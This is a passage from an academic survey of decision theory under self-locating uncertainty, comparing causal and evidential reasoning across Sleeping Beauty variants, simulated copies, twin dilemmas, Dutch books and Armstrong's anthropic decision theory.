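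A policy can be ratifiable without being the best one. Always pressing Right is also ratifiable, since a Beauty who expects to press Right on the other days gains $100 by pressing it today. The same problem arises in a variation on Piccione and Rubinstein's absent-minded driver, who passes two exits that he can't tell apart. Leaving at the first is worth 1, leaving at the second is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 2. If he expects to leave at any exit he sees, he is sure that he is at the first. If he drove on, he would leave at the second and get 0. So he leaves now, although always driving on would be worth twice as much. The theorem shows that a causalist *can* follow the best policy without regretting any step, but not how she could reach it from a worse one.

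### Others who are only roughly alike

Piccione and Rubinstein assume exact copies that all follow the same policy. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* extends their result to people and predictors whose behavior depends more loosely on the agent's. A dependence function F describes the connection. If the agent cooperates with probability p, the other party cooperates with probability F(p). For an exact copy, F(p) = p.

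The paper's main example has twins, Dorothea and Theodora, whom the police have caught robbing a bank. Each can cooperate by staying silent or defect by testifying. Theodora takes a drug that stops her forming memories, and she wakes twice to face the choice. She counts as cooperating only if she stays silent both times. Dorothea's payoffs are:

| | Theodora silent both times | Theodora testifies at least once |
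|---|---|---|
| Dorothea silent | 3 | 0 |
| Dorothea testifies | 5 | 2 |

Dorothea thinks that Theodora reasons much as she does but is more indecisive. At each awakening, Theodora stays silent with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Theodora would behave exactly this way if she ran three simulations of Dorothea at each awakening, followed the majority with probability 5/6, and did the opposite otherwise. Over two awakenings, she would run six simulations, and there is one Dorothea in her own cell. So by thirding, Dorothea gives a credence of 6/7 to being one of Theodora's simulations.

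If she is herself, silence costs her 2, whatever Theodora does. If she is a simulation, her choice matters only if the other two simulations at that awakening disagree, which has a probability of 2p(1 − p). Her silence then raises the chance that Theodora stays silent from 1/6 to 5/6. That helps only if Theodora is also silent at her other awakening, which has probability F(p), and the gain is then 3. Multiplied out, the gain is 4p(1 − p)F(p), and the causal advantage of silence is

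6/7 × 4p(1 − p)F(p) − 1/7 × 2

This is zero at p ≈ 0.36, which is the worst policy ex ante, and at p ≈ 0.88, which is the best and is worth about 2.19 to Dorothea. Always defecting is also ratifiable and is worth about 2.08. Always staying silent isn't ratifiable, because the three simulations would never split, so none of them could change the outcome alone.

A finite set of simulations can reproduce a dependence function F if and only if F can be written as a polynomial in the probabilities of the various acts, with no negative coefficients. If F is merely continuous, the agent can imagine larger and larger samples of simulations, with the other person responding to the observed frequencies of the acts. The best policies in these approximate problems approach the best policies in the real one. A third method requires F to be differentiable. The agent starts from the policy she expects to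 follow and imagines simulations that reproduce only the effects of small departures from it. She can ignore the rest of F because CDT requires only that she judge single acts correctly, given her policy.

The paper's most general method, "generalised generalised thirding", uses no simulations. It assigns each person or predictor a weight based on how strongly they respond to the agent's policy. The agent's credence in being them is proportional to that weight times their expected number of choices, and a rule translates her act into theirs. In a second version of the twins' story, Dorothea has a 20% chance of being confused and choosing at random, and Theodora's F(p) is √(0.8p + 0.1), which no finite set of simulations reproduces. With the weights the paper chooses, Dorothea's credence in being Theodora is 5/6. Silence then has a causal advantage of 5/6 × 0.6 − 1/6 × 2 = 1/6, which agrees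 with the best policy, certain silence.

These credences are hard to interpret as beliefs about anything. The paper's local simulation model of the same story gives Dorothea a credence of 2/3 in being Theodora, and infinitely many other values would support the same policies. In the first version, Theodora could run three more simulations at each awakening and ignore them, which would raise the credence from 6/7 to 12/13 without changing any advice. If Theodora is a twin with a similar mind who simulates nobody, Dorothea has no fact to be 6/7 confident about. The paper looks for beliefs that would justify a good policy, but a causalist may want an independent reason to hold them.

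### Where the method stops

The method can fail when the dependence function is discontinuous. As an invented example, suppose that Newcomb's predictor fills the opaque box if and only if the agent's probability of taking one box is at least 1/2. Her best policy is to take one box with a probability of exactly 1/2. CDT ratifies a mixed policy only if both acts look equally good, so her chance of being the predictor, combined with what she could achieve in that role, must exactly offset the $1,000 she would give up as herself. If the transparent box held $2,000 instead, the best policy would be the same, but the two acts would no longer look equally good unless her beliefs about who she is changed with the amount in the box. The paper rules out beliefs that depend on payoffs. It also proves the stronger result that, in one problem with a discontinuous dependence function, the best policy isn't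 ratifiable under any theory of self-location that meets two modest conditions. The theory must give some credence to being an exact copy whenever one may exist, and no credence to being in a situation that has no chance of arising.

Copies must also be able to randomise independently. In the paper's version of the "adversarial offer", an agent can pay $1 for one of two boxes or walk away. A predictor has simulated her and put $3 in whichever box the simulation didn't take, or in a random box if it took neither. If she and the simulation can't randomise separately, they always do the same thing, so she loses $1 if she takes a box and should walk away. But if she follows CDT, she pays for a box and loses her dollar, because she reasons that the box her simulation is less likely to have taken has at least a 1/2 chance of holding $3 and is therefore worth at least $1.50.

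The *ex ante* optimal policy here is the one with the highest expected utility conditional on the agent's following it, which is an evidential standard that a causalist need not accept. If Newcomb's predictor relied on the agent's DNA at birth, then committing at any later time to take only the opaque box wouldn't cause the predictor to fill it, and CDT would recommend committing to take both boxes.

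### When each copy is an egoist

Dorothea cares only about her own prison sentence. When she imagines being a simulation in Theodora's head, she still counts a gain of 3, although the simulation can't go to prison. She does so because the paper gives her the same utility function whether she is real or simulated. Piccione and Rubinstein's theorem has the same feature, and so does Conitzer's, in which Beauty wants to maximize the total payout.

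Suppose instead that each simulation cares only about what happens to itself and has nothing at stake. The causal advantage of silence is then 6/7 × 0 − 1/7 × 2 = −2/7 at every p, so Dorothea always testifies, even though her credence that she is a simulation is still 6/7.

More generally, an agent with the shared utility function adds up

Σ P(i) × (what subject i's act causes for everyone who counts)

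and an egoist adds up

Σ P(i) × (what subject i's act causes for subject i)

Every incentive that depends on the difference between these sums disappears for the egoist, including the $499,500 advantage of taking one box. Additivity doesn't prevent this. The one-way transfer is additive by Conitzer's definition, since the total is 10 if the simulated subject pays, minus 1 for each payment, but egoists who follow CDT still refuse to pay.

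The theorem still benefits egoists when each act affects only the person who performs it and the number of subjects is fixed for each outcome of the coin. Conitzer imagines a myopic Beauty who receives chocolate immediately after choosing and doesn't care about any other day. In his Left-or-Right game, a myopic thirder still chooses Right and so maximises the expected total, though she doesn't care about the total. A myopic halfer doesn't care about it either, so she makes no mistake by her own standards when she chooses Left. Conitzer thinks that such a Beauty's choices should clearly match her beliefs, but doubts that anyone could learn much from her about which beliefs are correct.

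### The deterministic twins

Joe Carlsmith argues that uncertainty about who one is can't rescue causal decision theory (CDT). His main example is the twin dilemma, in which two identical AI systems can each send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000. Because they get the same inputs, they would write the same thing on their whiteboards even if offered ten million dollars to write different things. So either both send the million or both take the thousand, and Carlsmith thinks taking the thousand would be crazy.

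Even if neither system knows which of the two it is, that uncertainty doesn't help CDT. Each wants money only for itself, and taking the thousand causes it to have $1,000 more, whichever one it is. A defender of CDT could say the copies ought to care about each other. Carlsmith replies that this is an objection to their goals, whereas a decision theory is supposed to guide agents' choices given the goals they have.

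The uncertainty can also disappear while the correlation remains. Carlsmith imagines that the copying process changes one twin's values, so that one wants to build utopias and the other paperclips. Each then knows who it is, and he thinks they should still cooperate if their choices are correlated strongly enough. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* similarly concedes that, when twins wear differently coloured shoes, CDT may fail to recommend the best policy if an agent considers only the people she could be, given what she sees.

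Carlsmith also objects to the numbers CDT uses. Suppose a system is 99% confident that its twin will take the thousand. Under CDT, sending is worth 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,000 and taking is worth $11,000. But a system that sends will get a million, not an average of $10,000, because its twin will have sent too.

A causalist can reply that causal values are for comparing acts against a fixed background, so only the $1,000 difference matters and the $10,000 was never a forecast. Asked what it expects to receive, a causal system can correctly answer that it and its twin will both take the thousand and have $1,000 each. It can add that pairs who send are richer because each has a twin who sends, though neither caused the other to send.

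The causalist can also question the claim that only the matching outcomes are possible. If the program is deterministic and will take the thousand, then it is also impossible for both systems to send. One critic of Carlsmith's argument points out that "if this system had sent, its twin would have sent" and "if this system had sent, its twin would still have taken the thousand" then both start from a contradiction. Logic alone can therefore prove both. Anyone who deliberates has to suppose some things that won't happen, and the causalist does so by supposing a different action in one room while holding the other room fixed.

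This weakens Carlsmith's argument, but the two suppositions still aren't equivalent. Before choosing, a system knows that its program rules out every mismatch, but not which of the matching outcomes it rules out. The $1,000 advantage comes from comparing each matching outcome with a mismatch.

A causalist who sticks to her view has to accept that both twins take the thousand. But she doesn't have to explain why the twins should cooperate while the simulated subject keeps her money, because she thinks none of them should give anything up. Anyone who wants to treat the two cases differently has to exclude less evidence than she does.

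## Restrictions on belief and on which correlations count

An evidentialist who wants the twins to cooperate but is uneasy about some of EDT's other advice can keep EDT and restrict the beliefs and correlations she uses with it. She can change how she weighs worlds with different numbers of subjects, ignore some of the correlations between her choice and other people's, or refuse to divide her credence equally among the subjects she might be.

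### Halfing as a cure for double counting

A thirder who follows EDT counts Sleeping Beauty's second awakening twice, so the obvious remedy is to remove the extra count from her credences. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, argues that evidentialists should be halfers and causalists should be thirders.

Suppose that at each awakening Beauty can pay x dollars for a ticket worth $1 if the coin landed tails. She wants as much money as possible over the whole experiment, and she is sure that she makes the same choice each time. Under EDT, the value of buying is:

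- Thirder: 1/3 × (−x) + 2/3 × 2(1 − x)
- Halfer: 1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × 2(1 − x)

Under EDT, the thirder buys at any price below $0.80 and the halfer at any price below about $0.67. On Sunday, Beauty expects to hold one losing ticket half the time and two winning tickets the other half, so her break-even price is also about $0.67. A thirder who pays $0.80 loses $0.20 per experiment on average. Under CDT, Beauty ignores the other day's ticket and pays up to her credence in tails.

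| | Highest price under EDT | Highest price under CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Thirder | $0.80 | $0.67 |
| Halfer | $0.67 | $0.50 |

A halfer who follows EDT counts the second awakening once, in the payoffs. A thirder who follows CDT also counts it once, in her credences. Both accept a bet exactly when

Σ N(w) × P(w) × X(w) > 0

where P(w) is Beauty's credence in world w before she considers her place in it, N(w) is the number of awakenings there, and X(w) is what the bet pays at each one. Briggs proves that nobody can make a Dutch book against an agent who bets this way. The proof compares Beauty with an imaginary gambler who bets only once in each world, with stakes scaled up by the number of awakenings Beauty can expect. That gambler is safe if she updates in the ordinary way, and any book that worked against Beauty would also work against her.

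A halfer who follows CDT can be Dutch-booked in the Sleeping Beauty problem. In Christopher Hitchcock's version, Beauty takes a bet on Sunday that wins $15 on tails and loses $15 on heads. At each awakening she takes another bet that wins $10 on heads and loses $10 on tails. A few extra cents make each bet attractive to her. She ends up $5 poorer however the coin lands. Under EDT she would count the loss at both tails awakenings, value the waking bet at 1/2 × 10 − 1/2 × 20 = −$5, and decline it. Hitchcock has the bookie sleep and wake on Beauty's schedule so that he never knows more than she does.

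Hitchcock blames this loss on the halfer's credences, while *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* blames CDT. The blog post *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* blames neither, and compares Beauty's bets to a game between two clones. A coin toss determines whether both clones' boxes hold $60 or nothing, and each empty box opened costs both clones $40. Whatever the other clone does, opening improves a player's expected payoff by $10, yet if both open, each expects to lose $10. According to the post, causalists do badly here only because their partners are causalists too, and Beauty's partner is herself on another day. The post concludes that she should accept the bet and the loss, because she can control only what she does now.

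If that is right, a sure loss doesn't show that a thirder who follows EDT is irrational either. But Briggs also has an argument for the pairing that doesn't involve bets. It uses the Brier score, which penalises a credence by the square of its distance from the truth. Let Beauty's credence in heads be h. After heads her penalty is (1 − h)², and after tails it is h² at each of two awakenings. There are two ways to work out what penalty she should expect:

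- Add the penalties within each world: 1/2 × (1 − h)² + 1/2 × 2h², which is lowest at h = 1/3
- Average them within each world: 1/2 × (1 − h)² + 1/2 × h², which is lowest at h = 1/2

Briggs thinks a causalist should add up her inaccuracy across the two days, while an evidentialist should average it. For the causalist, being inaccurate today doesn't cause her to be inaccurate on the other day. For the evidentialist, today's inaccuracy is decisive evidence of the same inaccuracy on the other day, so adding would penalise her too heavily. DiGiovanni's complaint about the bets applies to this argument too, since what Beauty should believe about a coin still depends on her decision theory.

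The incentives in the cases with copies remain even if evidentialists should be halfers. In the button case, each act leaves the woman certain how many copies there are, so she has no worlds of different sizes to weigh. The one-way transfer has two subjects whatever they do. Halfers and thirders differ over how to weigh worlds against each other, and Briggs notes that neither rule specifies how to divide credence within a world. So "not sim" is still worth $9 against about $2.01 for "sim", and paying in the transfer is still worth 4. When the copies are slightly unreliable, halfing strengthens the incentive to press "not sim".

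The pairing works for a Beauty who adds up her winnings over both days. An egoistic Beauty does not need it, because she counts only the ticket she is buying now.

### When the rooms differ

Halfing no longer solves the problem once the awakenings look different. In a variant called Technicolor Beauty, a second, independent fair coin determines whether Beauty sees red paper on Monday and blue on Tuesday, or the reverse. If she wakes and sees red, she can rule out the world where the first coin landed heads and Monday's paper was blue. Three worlds remain, all equally likely at the start, and the first coin landed heads in only one of them, so the standard version of halfing gives her a credence of 1/3 in heads.

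If she also expects to make the same choice whichever colour she sees, then under EDT she counts the second ticket in full after tails. She will again pay up to $0.80, although she is a halfer. Briggs considers this sensitivity to irrelevant information a reason to reject halfing. John Pittard objects that a halfer's credence in heads should stay at 1/2 here. Conitzer describes a version of halfing that would keep it there by treating Beauty's awakening as a random draw from the awakenings in her world, which gives her only a 1/2 chance of seeing red after tails.

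Conitzer also constructs a Dutch book that works against evidentialists on either version of halfing. Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday and remembers nothing of Monday on Tuesday. One fair coin makes Monday's room white or black. Another makes Tuesday's room either grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. She can make one bet on Sunday and another whenever she wakes in a white or black room:

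| | Second coin lands "grey" | Second coin lands "opposite" |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet | +22 | −20 |
| Bets in white or black rooms | −24 | +9 + 9 |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

The Sunday bet has an expected value of 1, so everyone accepts it. Suppose Beauty then wakes in a white room. It may be Monday with grey to follow, Monday with black to follow, or Tuesday after a black Monday. Halfers and thirders both assign each possibility a probability of 1/3, since each of these worlds has exactly one white awakening out of two. The random-draw version of halfing gives the same probabilities.

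The colours play symmetrical roles, so accepting the bet in a white room is strong evidence that she accepts it in a black one. If she treats that evidence as conclusive, the values under EDT are:

- Accept: 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4
- Refuse: 0

She accepts in both rooms and loses 2 for certain. Under CDT, the bet is worth 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2, so she declines.

Conitzer traces the mistake to selection bias. When Beauty is in a white room and imagines also accepting in a black room, she considers only worlds that contain a white room. This excludes the world where the room is black on Monday and grey on Tuesday, which is the only world where accepting in a black room loses money. When she is in a black room, she likewise overlooks the world where accepting in a white room loses money. On Sunday, the expected value of always accepting the waking bet is 1/2 × 18 − 1/2 × 24 = −3.

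The same loss can occur without memory loss. Conitzer replaces the two colours with two women, White and Black, who share a bank account and wake in separate rooms, and they lose money in the same way. If each woman had her own account and cared only about its balance, White would value the waking bet at −2 under EDT and decline it. As with Christiano's calculator, the problem arises only for an agent who adds up payoffs across several choices.

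### Counting only identical situations

An evidentialist can escape this Dutch book by treating her act as evidence only about choices made with exactly the same information. In the white room she would then hold her beliefs about the black room constant, and accepting would lower her expected payoff by 2.

Conitzer finds this unappealing. If we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we expect her to be kind to people on her right too, unless we have some special reason to think the side matters to her. The same goes for room colours. If a neurological examination showed that Beauty uses separate parts of her brain in white and black rooms, she could reasonably treat the choices as unrelated. But if it showed that colour has no influence on her decisions, EDT would still give bad advice, and one such case is enough for the objection.

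The Dutch book doesn't require perfect correlation either. Conitzer mentions that it still works if she is 99% sure of making the same choice in both rooms. If m is the probability that her choices match, accepting is worth 6m − 2 and refusing is worth 6(1 − m), so she accepts whenever m is above 2/3.

The restriction must therefore apply to Beauty's decisions, not her beliefs. She has good evidence about what she does in black rooms, and she would have to use it for prediction but ignore it when deciding. An evidentialist needs a reason to do this. She usually counts a twin's choice because her own choice is a reliable sign of it, and that reason applies equally to a twin in a room of another colour.

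The restriction also excludes the wrong incentives. Twins who wear blue and red hats have different information, so each would have to ignore the connection between their choices and take the thousand, even though both would gain by cooperating. In the transfer, the real and simulated subjects have exactly the same information, so the simulated one would still pay and lose.

That would change if a coin toss determined which of the two subjects woke in a red room and which in a blue one. A subject who sees red still has a credence of 1/2 that she is real, and with the correlation included, paying is still worth 4. If her choice in a red room may not count as evidence about a choice in a blue room, paying is 1 worse than refusing. The restriction therefore makes her refuse to pay only because the rooms are different colours.

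Conitzer suggests another restriction: EDT would apply only to evidence about the environment, such as a brain lesion or a demon's decision, and not to evidence about similar choices. He isn't sure that anyone can make this coherent. The button case shows why the two kinds of evidence are hard to separate. Pressing "not sim" is evidence about the environment, because it indicates that the computer is running no copies, but only because it is evidence of what the original pressed.

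### Holding features fixed

Dohrn, in *Egan and Agents*, proposes a restriction based on causes instead of information. One of its test cases is Coco, who loves chocolate and suffers from migraines. A pre-migrainous state causes both his migraines and his craving for chocolate, but chocolate doesn't cause migraines. He should be 90% confident that he is in that state if he eats chocolate, and 20% confident if he abstains. A migraine is worth −100 to him and chocolate 1. Under EDT, eating is worth −89 and abstaining −20, so he abstains, although this doesn't prevent a migraine.

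Under the proposed test, the agent looks for a feature that matters to her, is correlated with her act and doesn't causally depend on it. She then checks whether EDT would distort her comparison of her options both if the feature is present and if it is absent. If Coco is in the pre-migrainous state, EDT makes abstaining look better than it is, because it treats abstaining as evidence that he isn't. If he isn't in that state, EDT makes eating look worse than it is. He therefore knows in advance that EDT's comparison includes a difference between eating and abstaining that doesn't exist.

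When EDT fails this test, Dohrn tells the agent to adopt "fictive" credences for that decision only, giving the feature the same probability whatever she does. The default is the average of her conditional credences, which is 55% for Coco. Eating is then worth −54 and abstaining −55, so Coco eats the chocolate.

This differs from CDT when the feature affects what the act causes. In a case by Andy Egan, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to be rid of them, but he thinks that only a psychopath would press it, and he doesn't want to die. If his initial credence that he is a psychopath is low enough, CDT tells him to press. Suppose that being a psychopath is worth −10 to him, dying −100 and surviving in a world without psychopaths 20, and that his conditional credences are the same as Coco's. With the average of 55%, pressing is worth −51.5 and not pressing −5.5,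 so he leaves the button alone. (Dohrn sets Paul's initial credence at 25%. With these payoffs CDT would agree with him at that figure, and would tell him to press only if it were below 1/6.)

An evidentialist can question the word "misleading". Coco's credences are accurate, since people who abstain are less likely to get migraines. The supposed error lies in comparing his act with one he won't perform. One can call that an error only by assuming, as a causalist would, that his state would have been the same if he had acted differently. Dohrn acknowledges borrowing an idea from CDT but holds that the test has a purely epistemic motivation.

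Huw Price defends EDT without changing it. He argues that if Coco abstains merely to avoid bad news, his abstaining no longer indicates that he is healthy, since he has a motive that ordinary abstainers lack. But such a motive can't remove the correlation between copies, because a copy has the same motive. Dohrn makes a similar point about Newcomb's problem, where all one-boxers want the same good news.

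Although *Egan and Agents* doesn't discuss copies, its test is easy to apply to them. In the button case, whether the woman is the original is correlated with her act but not caused by it. Her credence that she is the original is 1/1,001 if she presses "sim" and 1 if she presses "not sim", so the average is just over 1/2. With that credence for both acts, the values are:

- Sim: about $6.00
- Not sim: about $5.00

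She now presses "sim", as she would under CDT. The modified theory's recommendation is also stable in the variant where copies earn $1 for "sim" and $2 for "not sim", where a causalist keeps changing her mind. It favours "sim" by only a tenth of a cent, however, and Dohrn allows an agent to depart from the simple average to avoid a serious risk, which could reverse the decision.

Fixing location doesn't affect the transfer, because each subject's credence that she is real is 1/2 whether or not she pays. Paying is still worth 4. To reverse the verdict, she must also fix the other subject's conduct, which is correlated with her act and causally independent of it. Averaging the conditional credences of 1 and 0 gives a probability of 1/2 that the other subject pays:

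- Pay: 1/2 × (5 − 1) + 1/2 × (−1) = 1.5
- Refuse: 1/2 × 5 + 1/2 × 0 = 2.5

This is CDT's answer, and the same step changes the result in the twin dilemma. With the other twin's probability of sending fixed at 1/2, sending is worth $500,000 and taking the thousand is worth $501,000, so the twins stop cooperating. Dohrn accepts the parallel result in Newcomb's problem, where the agent takes both boxes.

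Someone could fix location alone, which would reverse the verdict in the button case and leave the twins cooperating. But conduct meets all the same conditions, so the test gives no reason to fix only location. She would need to explain why she should exclude evidence about who she is but not evidence about what her twin does, and she would still have to accept that the simulated subject pays.

The modified theory corrects one of EDT's mistakes. John, who could pay a dollar to make his red lights less alarming, now gives torture the same probability whether or not he pays, so he keeps his dollar. The theory does less well with the woman who can buy a charity a lottery ticket and plans to copy herself if it wins. Her credence that the ticket is a winner is 91% if she buys it with that plan and 1% if she donates the $10 instead. The average is 46%, so the theory still values the ticket at $46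 for the charity. She would avoid the mistake by using 1% for both acts, but Dohrn rejects the general use of unconditional credences because it would lead Paul to press the button.

### Ranges of credence

The averaging result assumes indifference, meaning that a subject who might be any of N people gives each possibility a credence of 1/N. As Briggs notes, this means that if you think the world contains your duplicates, you should be very concerned about their welfare, since you might be one of them. Anyone who wants to avoid this conclusion can look for a weaker principle than indifference.

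Briggs offers a principle that requires equal credences only when the agent gives both possibilities a precise credence above zero. An agent could then be certain that she isn't a duplicate, which would lead her to press "sim" in the button case. She would also press "sim" if her credence that she is the original, given that she presses it, were above 7/8.

In the transfer, being certain without evidence that one is real makes matters worse. If p is a subject's credence that she is real, paying is worth 10p − 1, so a subject who is certain she is real values paying at 9. The simulated subject reasons the same way, so she is just as certain and also pays. If the subjects actually knew who they were, both would refuse.

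Weatherson argues against indifference by imagining that Dr. Evil has made infinitely many duplicates of a woman called Morgan and numbered them 0, 1, 2 and so on. If she gives every number the same credence, that credence must be zero. The credences then add up to zero, although she is certain that she has one of the numbers. This violates countable additivity, the principle that the probability of a countable set of exclusive possibilities is the sum of their probabilities.

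Weatherson then makes the duplicates immortal and has Dr. Evil wipe their memories every fifty years. Each has her serial number L on her left leg and the number of past wipes R on her right, and can see neither. If Morgan learned L, she should be certain that R is larger, because only finitely many values of R are no larger than L and infinitely many are larger. By the same reasoning, if she learned R, she should be certain that L is at least as large. She knows both of these things before looking at either leg. He takes this conflict to be good evidence against indifference, but not a decisive refutation, since some people reject countable additivity for independent reasons.

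The averaging result also loses its meaning with infinitely many subjects, because 1/N is no longer a usable credence. The arithmetic still works with two subjects or a thousand and one, so a critic needs a further reason to reject equal credences in those cases.

Weatherson also argues that ignorance doesn't justify a precise credence. An agent can treat two possibilities alike by giving both the same range of credence, say from 0.2 to 0.8, without giving either exactly 1/2. He also rejects a step in Elga's argument, the claim that Al's credence in heads should stay at 10% when Al wakes up knowing that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al.

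To show why it needn't, Weatherson describes a gambler, Mack, who rolls a die to choose among six horses. Jane knows this but knows nothing about the horses. When she learns that Mack has won, "the die landed on 2" becomes equivalent to "horse 2 won", so her credence about the die should become as vague as her credence about the horse. Al is in a similar position. If his credence that he is Al ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, his credence in heads after the news ranges from about 3% to 31%. Elga starts from a precise credence in heads and derives one about identity, whereas Weatherson starts from a vague credence about identity, which makes the credence in heads vague too.

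Suppose, then, that a subject in the transfer acts only when every credence in her range supports the same choice:

| Range of credence that she is real | Value of paying | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 3 to 5 | Pay |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 1 to 7 | Pay |
| 0 to 1 | −1 to 9 | None |

The incentive remains when her beliefs are moderately vague. If her range extends below 1/10, she no longer has a clear reason either to pay or to refuse, and she needs an additional rule for choosing under uncertainty. If the rule were to prepare for the worst, for instance, she would keep her money, because refusing guarantees 0 when both subjects choose alike.

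### Credence as concern

Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, goes further and argues that consistency is the only rational constraint on such credences. Her claim applies only to what she calls pure self-locating credences. When someone wakes without a clock, her possible waking times belong to different possible worlds, and a biological process determined which one is actual, so her credence about the time can reflect what she knows about that process. Dr. Evil and Dup, however, exist in the same world, and no process placed a particular person in one position or the other, so once the physical facts are settled, there is nothing further for a credence to reflect.

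People often defend equal credences on the grounds that copies who bet according to them will win the most money in total. Adlam replies that this argument assumes a goal. In her example, adapted from an idea of the philosopher David Albert, five copies of a woman are randomly assigned the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10 and spend a year in a coma, fed in proportion to their numbers. When they wake, each bets on which number she has. If every copy's winnings matter equally, they should all bet on 1, since two of them will be right. If heavier copies' winnings matter more, they should all bet on 10. No experiment could reveal which credences are better, because the choice of goal already determines them. She concludes that such credences function as a "caring measure", a record of how much the agent values each person's winnings.

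On this view, the egoist's evidential value becomes

V(a) = Σ cᵢ × uᵢ(a)

where the weights cᵢ can't be negative and add up to 1, but are otherwise up to her. The plain average is only one option. In the transfer, a subject pays if she gives the real subject a weight above 1/10. She pays because of how much she values the real subject's winnings, and indifference can't force that concern on her. This resembles Armstrong's suggestion that we should start from an agent's preferences and infer her concept of identity from them.

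An egoist can object that she cares only about whoever she is, and that her weights are credences about who that is, not measures of concern. Giving Dup's welfare no weight won't make the torture hurt Dr. Evil any less if he turns out to be Dup. Adlam can answer that no strategy would benefit Dr. Evil more than his duplicate, since he can't tell the two apart, and that repeated trials wouldn't help because nobody could track "the same" subject from one trial to the next. This shows that bets can't test his credences, but not that he has no better reason for one credence than for another.

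Adlam addresses other reasons separately. She compares indifference about location to indifference about ordinary outcomes, which runs into Bertrand's paradox because dividing the same possibilities in different ways gives different "equal" probabilities. She therefore denies that indifference is a basic principle of rational belief.

But subjects are not free to choose the weights if they can tell their experiences apart. Adlam gives the example of two copies who wake with differently coloured hair, where one of the dyes stings. If the copy with sore eyes doesn't know which dye stings, her uncertainty is about an ordinary fact of chemistry. The painted rooms likewise make the uncertainty in the transfer case about an ordinary fact. A subject who sees red is unsure how a fair coin landed, and on Adlam's account she can take her credence of 1/2 from the coin. Weatherson could still object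 that the coin's outcome has become as uncertain as the subject's identity. If the subject accepts the 1/2, paying is worth 4 again, unless she also refuses to treat her choice in a red room as evidence about the choice in a blue one.

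## The view that a policy should be chosen before you know who you are

An agent who can't find the right credences about who she is might try to choose without them. On the policy view, she asks which rule of action would be best from a standpoint where she hasn't yet learned which subject is hers, and she follows that rule when the time comes. Writing π for a policy, she ranks policies by

V(π) = Σ P(w) × U(w, π)

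where P(w) is the ordinary probability of world w, such as 1/2 for each side of a fair coin, and U(w, π) is the value of that world if everyone who reasons as she does follows π. The general theory of this kind is updateless decision theory (UDT). Its name comes from the fact that the agent goes on choosing by her original probabilities, whatever she observes.

The formula has no term for who the agent is. An impartial agent doesn't need one, but an egoist's utilities depend on who she is as well as on which world is actual. She therefore has to decide whose payoff counts as hers before she can specify U, and most of the problems with the policy view start with that decision.

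### Armstrong's principles

Armstrong calls his version anthropic decision theory. He uses three principles to work out what Sleeping Beauty should pay for the coupon that pays £1 if her coin landed tails, without deciding what probability she should give tails when she wakes.

Consistency over time allows an agent to commit to a later decision, unless her later self will forget the commitment or want something different. On Sunday, a Beauty who cares only about a cause, such as making paperclips, works out that if she pays £x at every awakening, the cause's expected gain is £(1 − 3x/2). She therefore commits to buying at any price below £2/3. Her decisions at the two awakenings after tails are linked, so she can't buy at one and refuse at the other, and she leaves that combination out of her calculation.

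In the incubator version of the problem, a machine creates one person after heads and two after tails, so nobody exists on Sunday to make a commitment. To cover this case, Armstrong adds that outside details are irrelevant, so identical agents with identical choices, consequences and probabilities should decide alike, however they came to exist. Suppose Beauty had forgotten everything before Monday, and someone offered to sell her those memories back for just long enough to make her decision. It seems she shouldn't pay, because nothing she remembered would bear on the coupon. So the newly created people should also buy below £2/3, as if an earlier Beauty had committed them to it. Armstrong's earlier *Anthropic Decision Theory III* covered this case with an axiom that copies who share their knowledge and preferences never give up anything of value to change each other's decisions. It also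 notes that people usually assume copies are selfish towards each other, in which case the copies don't share preferences.

For selfish agents he needs the principle that inside details are irrelevant too, so that only the possible linked decisions and their utilities matter. This lets him give a psychologically selfish Beauty the average utilitarian's price of £1/2. A physically selfish Beauty expects 1/2 − 3x/4, half of what a total utilitarian expects. Halving all of an agent's utilities doesn't change her choices, so this Beauty pays up to £2/3, as the total utilitarian does.

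Armstrong responds to the objection that this last principle assumes EDT by arguing that even a causal decision theorist would want other agents, including her own future copies, to follow it. Armstrong adds that selfish agents could treat it as a deal that benefits them all. That is plausible for the coupon, where the two women after tails are in the same position. In the one-way transfer, the deal benefits both subjects only if each takes into account a chance of being the real one.

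These principles move the dispute between halfers and thirders from beliefs to values, and some of its problems come along. Suppose Beauty cares about the average welfare of a population that includes Ω people besides her copies. Setting her expected gain to zero gives a highest price of

x = 2(1 + Ω)/(4 + 3Ω)

This is £0.50 with no bystanders, about £0.57 with one and about £0.65 with ten, and it approaches £2/3 as the population grows. Halfers have the same difficulty, because their credences shift when they enlarge their reference class, the set of observers from which they treat themselves as a random draw.

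Armstrong thinks the move to values also removes the absurdity in Nick Bostrom's story of the presumptuous philosopher. In the story, physics gives equal support to a universe with a trillion observers and to one with a trillion trillion times as many, and a thirder bets on the larger universe at enormous odds. Suppose the smaller universe contains one such philosopher and the larger a trillion trillion. A total utilitarian should accept odds of a trillion trillion to one, because in the larger universe all those philosophers win together. A selfish philosopher should bet at even odds, since he collects only once, but this holds only if his selfishness is psychological. By the reasoning that gave £2/3 for the coupon, a physically selfish philosopher would bet like the utilitarian, because any particular philosopher is far more likely to exist in the larger universe.

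### Agents who are not identical

When agents differ, it is no longer obvious that they make one decision. Armstrong defines a linking as a restriction on the joint decisions two agents could reach, such as "we will choose alike". A linking is self-confirming if both agents make it true when they believe it. In the prisoner's dilemma, two prisoners who believe they will choose alike both stay silent, so they do choose alike. If they believe they will choose differently, both confess, which makes their belief false.

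An agent who follows anthropic decision theory accepts a self-confirming linking with anyone who would do the same, and maximises expected utility given that linking, using ordinary probabilities. Suppose that each Beauty who cares only about her cause has an independent 50% chance of liking the coupon's colour enough to value it at 5 pence extra. They can still count on buying together below £2/3 and refusing together above about £0.72. If they believed they would agree at a price between those two, a Beauty who liked the colour would buy and one who didn't would refuse, which would undermine the belief.

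Armstrong offers this part of the theory as a practical way for agents to gain, and doesn't claim that rationality requires it. Agents who differ may disagree about how to divide the gains from cooperation, and he simply assumes they have agreed on a method.

### The two test cases

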